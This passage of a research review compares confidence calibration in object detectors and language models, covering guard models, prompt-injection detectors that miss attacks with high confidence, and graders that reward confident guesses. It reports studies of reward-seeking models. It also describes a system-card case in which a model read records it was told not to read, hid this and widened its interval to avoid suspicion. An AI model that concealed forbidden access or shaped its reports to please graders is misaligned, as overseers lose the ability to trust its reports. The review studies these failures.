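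Li and colleagues also trained a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity to predict success on maths. The probe's error was 0.12 on maths but 0.71 on programming. The model solved 77% of the programming tasks, so to be that far off, the probe must have rated most of the model's working programs as very unlikely to work.

The reward has to include correctness because a model can be perfectly calibrated by failing every problem and reporting zero confidence. One of their experiments illustrates this. They trained a model first for accuracy and then for calibration alone, and in the second stage it began to refuse easy maths problems or give trivial replies, with a stated confidence of 0.003 in one case.

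*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a model gives one confidence number before it reasons and another after it answers. The first number is rewarded for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether the answer is right. The researchers trained two models on maths problems with numerical answers, and tested the second number on three other question sets. They also trained the same models with RLCR. The table gives the ECE for both methods and the accuracy of the CALIBER models.

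| Question set | Accuracy, 7B | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 78% | 0.092 | 0.028 | 82% | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 38% | 0.149 | 0.093 | 58% | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 63% | 0.161 | 0.082 | 57% | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 5% | 0.546 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.437 | 0.399 |

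The 30-billion-parameter model provides the best example of transfer in this research. Its accuracy was 24 points lower on GPQA than on maths, but its ECE was almost the same. Training with the reward had evidently helped it recognise hard questions, which a fixed correction curve cannot do.

That ability was limited on SimpleQA, where the errors imply that the two CALIBER models stated average confidences of about 35% and 45% but got 5% of the questions right. Always stating 5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than their 0.163 and 0.214. The maths results are also slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

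### Recalibration without labels

Labelled answers are often scarce in a new setting, so researchers may want to recalibrate without them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between two answers as a substitute for correctness. The model answers each calibration question twice. The researchers record a 1 if the answers agree and a 0 if they don't, then fit an isotonic regression that predicts these outcomes from the first answer's score. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

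A single 0 or 1 gives little information about one question, but averaging these values over many questions with similar scores gives an estimate of how often the model would repeat its answer. Zollo and colleagues prove that the corrected score approaches this agreement rate as the number of calibration questions grows, provided that the new questions come from the same distribution. The proof does not cover correctness, since a model can be consistently wrong.

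They tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. On familiar questions, the correction reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. They then fitted it on one kind of question and tested it on another:

| Confidence method | New languages | New maths set | New question-answering set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
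| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from internal activity, corrected | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The correction worked when only the language of the maths problems changed, but it made the token probabilities worse when carried over from one collection of maths problems to another. A corrected score learned from the model's internal activity was more robust, but on the new maths set it was barely better than the raw token probabilities.

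The method in the last row had the lowest error under all three kinds of shift. It measures agreement afresh on each question, so it has no fitted correction that could become outdated. But it needs 100 extra answers per question, which would take a lot of compute for an agent that works for hours.

### Corrections for agents

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) fits a correction to the whole record of an agent's work. It uses the token probabilities at each step to compute 48 quantities, such as the confidence at the first and last steps and how much it varied in between. The correction is similar to Platt scaling, but uses a weighted sum of these quantities instead of a single score. The table shows results for the version that keeps only the most useful quantities, and compares corrections fitted on another question set with corrections fitted directly on the one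 tested.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in how the agents reason, and the successful transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA to their similar answer formats. A change in the success rate may explain much of the pattern more simply. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred correction had an AUROC of 0.645 and the directly fitted one 0.644. The ranking was therefore intact and only the confidence values were wrong, as the base-rate calculation predicts.

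The agents' uncorrected confidence also supports this. The token probabilities from the final step had an ECE of 0.10 on SimpleQA, 0.42 on GPQA and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam. The last figure is possible only if the agents were confident and usually wrong.

Fitting the correction on more varied data helped. Zhang and colleagues fitted one on all seven question sets combined and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with about 0.26 for corrections fitted on a single field and 0.142 for one fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that results from stating 50% for every task, whatever the success rate. The combined correction was therefore reasonably calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, but a supervisor could learn little from it about which ones had failed.

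The smallest calibration errors in this study may be unreliable because another language model marked the agents' answers. It disagreed with human experts 5% to 10% of the time, so an ECE of 0.03 is smaller than the possible error in the marking.

### One method tested on images and text

Most studies cover either images or language, which makes the two fields hard to compare. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same training method on both. The paper found that image classifiers and language models were best calibrated early in training. Later training made them much more overconfident but only slightly more accurate. The method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities. A second penalty uses the copy's internal features to keep confidence lower on examples far from the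 typical member of a class.

On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, EUA-Cal had a lower calibration error than most of the rival methods at every level of severity. The test used models that classify whole images, so it leaves out the boxes and missed objects that complicate detection.

For the language test, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions (ARC-Easy) and tested it on three other multiple-choice datasets. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

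| Question set | Accuracy with EUA-Cal | ECE, standard fine-tuning | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, as in training | 93% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| SciQ, science | 92% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science | 78% | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 73% | 25.4% | 12.5% |

EUA-Cal cut the error by about half on the two harder or less similar sets, and by more than half on SciQ. But the error stayed low only on SciQ, where accuracy was almost the same as on the training questions. On the harder science questions, the error was 9.3%, compared with 3.6% for a model fine-tuned on that set with the same method.

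### Which shifts the repairs survived

| Repair | Worked on | Failed or weakened on |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression for detectors, Kuzucu and colleagues | Corrupted images and simulated fog | Photographs from another collection |
| Calibration rewards, Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues | Partly on new subjects with moderate accuracy | Obscure facts, with 5% accuracy |
| Confidence before answering, Li and colleagues | Partly on programming and factual questions, depending on model size | Programming for the 3B model, factual questions for the 7B model |
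| Label-free isotonic regression, Zollo and colleagues | New languages | Another collection of maths problems |
| Corrections for agents, Zhang and colleagues | Similar factual questions | Much harder exams |
| Early-model penalty, Xie and colleagues | Corrupted images and science questions of similar difficulty | Harder or different questions, though still better than no repair |

For both object detectors and language models, recalibration tended to keep working when only the input's appearance or language changed, as with blur, simulated fog or translated questions. It was much less reliable on a different dataset of images or questions. For language models, the largest failures came with large drops in accuracy. The detector results fit this pattern less well, since isotonic regression still helped on corrupted street scenes where the detection error was 80%.

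Good results on familiar data do not show which recalibration method will work on new data. Finlay and colleagues trained another version of their smaller model with the two targets swapped, so that the confidence stated after the answer had to match the average success rate. On familiar maths problems, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.028 for the normal version. On SimpleQA, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the normal one. A developer who tested only on maths would have slightly preferred the swapped version, even though it failed more badly on SimpleQA.

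## What changes when inputs are hostile or the model has a reason to misreport?

A team can measure a detector's error rate on labelled foggy images, or a language model's on questions about a new subject, and the result should hold for similar inputs later. It does not hold when an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors, because the attacker can keep trying until one works. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of harmful messages, each time with 99% confidence that the message is safe. That confidence may be well calibrated over all traffic. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through, and every one that gets through is harmful despite the filter's 99% confidence that it is safe.

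Training can also lead a model to misreport its confidence. If it was rewarded for sounding sure, or for whatever its grader liked, its stated confidence may reflect what was rewarded instead of how likely it is to be right. Labelled data from the new setting would then help only if the model reports its confidence in the same way when nobody is grading it.

### Calibration of guard models

Much of the research on confidence under attack concerns guard models, language models that classify a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe. A guard model usually gives its verdict as a token, and developers compute its confidence from the logits of the two possible verdicts, as with lettered exam options. With two options, the confidence in the chosen verdict is never below 0.5.

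*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Even the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses. The error varied greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the ECE for three of the models on prompts.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | Average of seven prompt sets |
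|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 9.0% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 13.9% | 8.8% | 16.1% |
| WildGuard | 33.8% | 6.3% | 14.4% |

HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while the OpenAI Moderation set mixes harmful and harmless messages. Llama-Guard was the best calibrated of the three on the mixed set and by far the worst on HarmBench. WildGuard was the worst on the mixed set and the best on HarmBench.

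Liu and colleagues then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. WildGuard classified these very well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the guard model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But WildGuard's ECE was 34.9%, so its confidence was poorly calibrated, which the classification results alone would not have shown.

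Most of the 34.9% ECE must come from underconfidence if it describes the same prompts as the F1 score of 92.8%. That F1 score is possible only if at most 13.4% of the verdicts are wrong. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong verdicts, so overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to the ECE. The other 21 points or more must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Guard models were generally overconfident in this study, but WildGuard seems to have been mostly right and underconfident on jailbreak prompts.

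Guard models' calibration on responses depended on which model wrote them. On responses to jailbreaks, WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala did. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore change its guard model's calibration even if it keeps the same guard model.

None of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried solved these problems. Temperature scaling, fitted on one small benchmark, lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, measures a guard model's bias on a blank input and removes it from all other verdicts. This helped most of the guard models slightly on prompts. But WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every message. This lowered WildGuard's ECE from 6.3%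 to 0.1% on HarmBench, where "unsafe" is the right verdict, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set.

### Newer guard models

Some later guard models are better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one called LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict the verdict directly. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the message is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

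score = log P(message | unsafe) − log P(message | safe)

A standard formula turns this score into a probability. On held-out benchmarks, the average ECE was 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. Lek and colleagues argue that a guard model trained only to predict a verdict can rely on a few alarming words. For example, WildGuard was right about only 77% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, compared with 88% for LLaDA-Guard.

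Reasoning before the verdict can make the score less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. For a reasoning guard model, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, probably because the reasoning settles the verdict before the model writes it. With almost no scores between the extremes, an operator has little room to adjust the threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless messages, the reasoning guard model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches.

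*UniGuard* (2026) aims for caution rather than exact calibration. Its training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a human reviewer can deal with a low-confidence verdict but will probably never see a confident wrong one.

Developers can also train a separate model to estimate whether a guard model's verdict is right. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) did this with probes for three safety classifiers. On familiar data, the probes were very well calibrated, with an ECE between 1.1% and 1.4%.

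*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) sets a harder test by always evaluating the estimator on a dataset it has not seen. The 13 datasets include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. On average, Qwen3Guard's verdicts were right 68% of the time and GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 69%, and both models missed about half of the inputs they should have flagged. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples from other datasets, judged whether verdicts were right with up to 79% accuracy for Qwen3Guard and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

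Probabilities from other estimators could still rank the verdicts usefully on unseen datasets, even where their calibration had deteriorated. But to keep the error rate at 15%, an operator would have had to discard about half of the verdicts from one guard model and a larger share from the others.

### Attacks that get through with high confidence

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors on data unlike the benchmark used to set their thresholds. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the data. On the missed attacks, the detectors' average confidence that there was no attack was always at least 99%, so sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer would have caught very few of them.

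Such misses barely raise the ordinary calibration error (ECE). In one test, with 60 documents that contained an attack and 778 that didn't, one detector had an ECE of 0.062, even though its scores on the attacks averaged 0.907 below the ideal score of 1. Attacks made up only 7.2% of the documents, so even scoring every attack 0 would add at most 0.072 to a detector's ECE.

The attack-only figure has a weakness, because it isn't a calibration error in the usual sense. A detector that gave all 838 documents an attack probability of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its attack-only error would be 0.93. The stronger reason to worry about confident misses is that an attacker can change how common attacks are. Suppose a detector gives a score near zero to nine out of ten attacks and to every harmless document. In the mix that Biswas used, 6.5% of the documents with such a score would contain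 an attack. If the attacker sends as many attacks as there are harmless documents, the share rises to 47%. The same base-rate problem undermines fitted corrections, but here the attacker causes it deliberately.

Attacks can also change the confidence that a language model states in its own answers. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that hostile changes to the input could badly distort this stated confidence and often changed the answer as well. Even subtle changes that preserved the meaning could do this. Common defences were mostly ineffective, and some made the problem worse. The attacks aimed to lower confidence, so the study doesn't show how easily an attacker could raise a model's stated confidence in a wrong answer.

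Scores can also shift without hostile intent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models gave noticeably different safety scores to paraphrases of the same sentence. Ordinary users come across the wording that gets the most favourable score only by chance, but an attacker can search for it.

### Why grading rewards confident guesses

Even without an attacker, a model's training may discourage it from reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, answering earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way.

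They propose to penalise wrong answers, as RiskEval does, and to state in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 6 points on average.

The argument explains why models guess, but not why a model would state 95% confidence in a guess that has a 30% chance of being right. If training rewards only the answer, it does not directly correct the stated confidence. If graders gave better marks to answers that sound sure, training would push the stated confidence upwards.

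Overconfidence can also come from how a training algorithm scales rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random events. With GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the models gave the highest available probability to every event with a true probability above 50% and the lowest to every event below it. Their ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for models trained with the other algorithms. Removing the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation made the GRPO-trained models well calibrated too.

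A simplified calculation shows how that step could make a model so overconfident. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a model that forecasts about 80% is rewarded based on squared error. When the event happens, the forecast is 0.2 too low, and training pushes it up a little. When the event doesn't happen, the forecast is 0.8 too high, and training pushes it down four times as hard. The event happens four times as often as it doesn't, so the pushes balance. But if all the forecasts that GRPO compares concern the same outcome, dividing by their standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The upward pushes are more common, so the forecast rises to the maximum, even though the reward favours accurate forecasts.

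### Reward-seeking

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to produce whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

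The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

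The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

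On average over 14 tests, versions from later in the run also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. When neither of the two parties described in the documents was a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during the run.

None of these tests involved confidence scores, and released models go through safety training that these versions lacked. But graders can reward confidence scores too. If a model reports accurate confidence because it expects a grader to check, a calibration test shows only how it behaves under that expectation. Højmark and colleagues argue that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to its developers' intentions. The model's stated confidence could therefore mean something different in use, even if the inputs look exactly like those in the test.

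### Evidence of deliberate misreporting

A wrong confidence number does not by itself show that a model intends to mislead. It may only reflect learned phrasing, a possibility that *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also raises. Some habits, such as rounding, clearly involve no such intent. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence numbers that chat models stated in LifeEval were multiples of five, because models round much as people do.

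To show deliberate misreporting, researchers would need evidence that the model had a better estimate available and that its stated number moved away from that estimate when it had something to gain. Miao and Ungar's probes suggest that models can contain a better estimate than the one they state, but the experiment gave the models no reason to hide it. RiskEval varied the penalty for wrong answers, and the models' stated confidence barely changed. This is weak evidence against strategic reporting, because the penalty didn't depend on the confidence they stated.

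The method Højmark and colleagues used could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents claiming that graders reward high confidence, and another on documents claiming that they reward accurate confidence. If the copies reported different confidence levels but had the same accuracy and internal estimate, learned phrasing would be a poor explanation for the difference. No such experiment seems to have been published.

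The clearest known case involves a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value, rather than a confidence score. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an earlier version that had instructions not to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. The model accidentally wrote too broad a search, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened the interval around the answer, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". At that point, internal features that the researchers associate with avoiding suspicion and with strategic manipulation were active.

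This case meets the standard because the model had the exact value, its written reasoning included a motive for hiding that, and its internal activity was consistent with the motive. However, it is a single transcript, and Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version. The model also understated its certainty, so a developer checking only for overconfidence would have missed it. No published case seems to show a model deliberately inflating a confidence score.

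### Can the reward make honest reporting pay?

Developers could choose a reward that makes honesty the best strategy. With the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, Y − (c − Y)², a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. Even a purely reward-seeking model should then report honestly.

This works only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated number. Suppose graders also give a small bonus, b × c, for sounding sure. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is then highest at

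c = p + b ÷ 2

up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.2, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 70%.

Training may also fail to produce the best strategy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses only the confidence values that the model produces, so if a model never states 40%, training can't reinforce that value even when it would get a higher reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the calibration reward pushed stated confidence towards the extremes.

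A harder problem is that the reward needs a known outcome. Graders can check a maths answer against a key and a software patch against tests, but they have nothing to check against when a developer asks a model how likely it is that a new system is hiding a dangerous ability. Honest reporting on such questions would have to carry over from questions that graders can check, and this is least certain for a reward-seeking model.

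If the grader can be fooled, the reward is highest for the wrong confidence, even on questions the grader covers. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of a model's answers to some type of question, but only 70% are correct. Y in the formula then records whether the grader accepted the answer, so the model earns the most by stating 90%. The model would also look perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same grader.

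## Which failure patterns appear in both fields, and which do not?

Researchers usually test detectors and language models on different inputs, so similar results need not reflect a similar weakness. Vision-language models allow a closer comparison because they are language models that accept images as well as text. They can perform the same tasks as a detector, such as determining whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and state their confidence in words.

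### Hard photographs and corrupted ones

In an early test from December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked two models questions about 39 difficult photographs from Japan. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 62.6%. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 88.4%. For a photograph of five octopuses, GPT-4V gave a count of one with 100% confidence.

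The two models were about equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain why GPT-4V was better calibrated. In the study's text-only tests, however, accuracy alone explains why GPT-4 had a lower calibration error than GPT-3.5 on maths word problems. Both models stated an average confidence of 99.8%, but GPT-4 solved 93% of the problems and GPT-3.5 only 25%.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) added noise, blur and JPEG compression to images, using corruptions from an object detector benchmark. On 29 hard questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three models rose with the severity of each corruption because accuracy fell faster than stated confidence. By contrast, corruption barely changed the detectors' calibration error in Oksuz and colleagues' tests.

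A likely reason is that a detector can skip an object it cannot make out, which removes the object from the calculation, whereas a language model usually answers a direct question. The exceptions fit this explanation. GPT-4V refused to answer hard questions more often than the other models, and it had the lowest ECE, which excluded refusals.

They also gave the models 13 counting tasks and asked for a range that would contain the true number with 95% confidence. In most conditions, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it, even though the models' single best guesses were often close.

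### The same problem as an image and as text

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of stated confidence. GPT-4.1 answered 65% of questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, with an ECE of 0.321. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, it answered 43% correctly, with an ECE of 0.535. If its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy at every confidence level, that confidence averaged about 97% on both sets.

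OpenAI's o3, which can use images in its reasoning, did much better. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 56% between the same two sets, and its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.111. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's average confidence must have fallen, from at least 69% to at most 67%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better result to reasoning with images, but they could not examine the cause because the only two models of this kind in the study were closed OpenAI models.

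They also gave the models the same problems as images and as text, for example a mathematical function shown as a graph or written as a formula. On the maths problems, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.111 with images and 0.007 with text. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, the figures were 0.353 and 0.008. Subject matter cannot explain these gaps, but difficulty may, because the models found the text versions easier. Across all subjects, o3 was slightly better calibrated on images than on text.

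### Stated and token-level confidence

A detector gives one score per box, but a vision-language model can give both a stated confidence and a token-level confidence for the same answer. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven models in *Instinct vs. Reflection*. On MMBench, a general set of questions about images, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a better ECE than its token-level confidence (0.060 against 0.076) but a worse AUROC (0.70 against 0.91). A developer who chose by ECE would therefore pick the score that is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the five open models, token-level confidence was better on both measures.

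*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on food photographs with simulated camera faults, using 100 images per condition. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. Its average stated confidence fell by 3 points and its average token-level confidence by 6.

On clean images, Ferdous reports an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.92 for token-level confidence and 0.49 for stated confidence. The model made only one mistake in 100 images, so both figures depend on where that one answer ranks. Under severe glare, it made 13 mistakes, and token-level confidence was still better, at 0.91 against 0.69. Under severe low light, it made 78, and token-level confidence no longer had an advantage, at 0.62 against 0.68.

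The study also shows that a correction fitted on clean images can worsen calibration in low light. On clean images, the model's confidence was about 90%, but it was right 99% of the time, so temperature scaling raised its scores. The fitted temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns a score of 0.87 into 0.98. This lowered the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756, because the model was already far too confident there.

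### Questions about a single object

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, used the POPE test, which asks whether a named object is in an image. Some of the absent objects are random. Others, called adversarial, often appear with objects that are in the image, as a fork does with a plate. Before any extra training, three of the four models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on the adversarial questions than on the random ones. InternVL2's ECE was 0.070 on random questions and 0.185 on adversarial ones.

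Zhao and colleagues then trained the models to lower their stated confidence when an object is hard to see. They located the relevant object in each training image, traced its outline and added noise inside it. The more noise they added, the lower the confidence the model had to state. This reduced InternVL2's ECE on the adversarial questions to 0.129. In an ablation with Qwen2-VL, adding noise to the whole image did not help.

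Each training image's confidence label is based on how much noise the image has, but nobody checked whether models are right about images labeled "60%" 60% of the time. This may be one reason the gains were uneven. For example, Qwen2-VL's ECE on random questions fell only from 0.412 to 0.405.

POPE also gives the model the name of the object, which a driver's camera does not. *LMM-Det* (2025) reports that general vision-language models, when asked to find all the objects in an image, propose few boxes and therefore miss many objects.

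### Models for driving

In *AUTOTRUST*, Xing, Hua and colleagues (2024) asked six models questions about driving scenes and then asked whether they were sure of their answers. The score is the share of answers where a model reported confidence and was right, or reported uncertainty and was wrong. DriveLM-Challenge, a model fine-tuned for driving, had the best score, 71.2%, although only 35.5% of its answers were right. It would have scored 64.5% by reporting uncertainty about every answer. The published figures imply that it reported confidence in only about 9% of its answers, most of them correct. LLaVA-v1.6, a general model, reported confidence in almost every answer, so its score of 54.2% was nearly the same as its accuracy.

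*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of 1,117 questions about street scenes, such as how many cars are visible. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare |
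|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B, for driving | 35.3 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, for driving | 50.0 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 |

For the three general models, the ECE rose by at least as much as accuracy fell, so their confidence probably did not fall. The two driving models changed less. Mammen and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the confidence values used to compute the ECE, so these results may concern token-level rather than stated confidence.

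Discrimination was measured with a separate uncertainty score that also accounts for how much an answer depends on the image. With glare, the score's AUROC for DriveFusionQA fell from 0.62 to 0.55. Checking only the model's accuracy and ECE would have missed this decline, because both improved slightly.

### Six patterns compared

The table combines these results with those for detectors and for models that work only with text.

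| Pattern | Detectors | Language and vision-language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder | Mahin and colleagues found a higher calibration error at night for Faster R-CNN and DETR, but not for YOLOv8n | Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence grew with difficulty, though more slowly in reasoning models | Partly recurs |
| A correction fitted on old data loses its benefit | Kuzucu and colleagues' correction helped in simulated fog but not on photographs from another collection | Zhang and colleagues' correction for agents had an ECE of 0.504 on a much harder exam | Recurs |
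| Averages hide badly calibrated subgroups | Küppers and colleagues reduced SSD's error to 1.3%, but it was 10.7% when they also grouped boxes by size | Liu and colleagues found an average error of 14.4% for WildGuard on prompts, but 33.8% on one benchmark | Recurs |
| Near-familiar inputs are harder to flag than plainly foreign ones | Oksuz and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.85 on similar images and above 0.99 on house numbers | Zhao and colleagues found a higher ECE for plausible absent objects than for random ones in three of four models | Partly recurs |
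| The choice of metric changes the ranking | Kuzucu and colleagues found that the best method depended on the threshold at which they measured D-ECE | Dang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was better by ECE and worse by AUROC | Recurs |
| What the model fails to mention carries no score | Mahin and colleagues' YOLOv8n missed 75% of people at night with a calibration error of 1.4% | Omissions have no score in open-ended answers, but Biswas found that missed attacks do get one, with high confidence that they are harmless | Partly recurs |

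Difficulty is rated "partly" because detectors can become less accurate without becoming more overconfident. Language models show the pattern more consistently, but o3's results with images are an exception.

The evidence from language models on near-familiar inputs is indirect. Oksuz and colleagues measured how well detectors recognise that an input is unusual, whereas a high ECE on plausible absent objects shows only that a language model's stated confidence is less accurate there. Researchers could test recognition in language models by mixing familiar questions with slightly and very unfamiliar ones, and measuring how well confidence separates them.

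Whether an omission has a confidence score depends on the question. If a doctor asks a model to list the medicines that interact with a drug, an interaction it leaves out has no confidence score. If the doctor asks about two particular medicines, the model has to answer yes or no and can give a confidence for either answer. Counting questions fall between these cases, because a count is wrong if the model overlooks even one object. When GPT-4V counted one octopus instead of five, its wrong answer had a confidence score, whereas a detector that found only one of the five could have reported a single correct box with a well-calibrated score.

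### Problems that detectors mostly lack

All six patterns appear in both fields, at least to some degree. The clearest differences come from how a language model produces its reported confidence and from the range of tasks people give it.

Prompt wording can change a language model's stated confidence. With an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.431 on Xuan and colleagues' image problems. The ECE fell to 0.365 when the prompt told the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before solving the problem. Accuracy also rose by about three points, which could explain half of the improvement. Another prompt, which asked for several candidate answers, gave an ECE of 0.447, slightly worse than the ordinary prompt. Zhao and colleagues worded their question as if someone else had given the answer, because they found that models often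 gave inflated ratings when asked about their own confidence.

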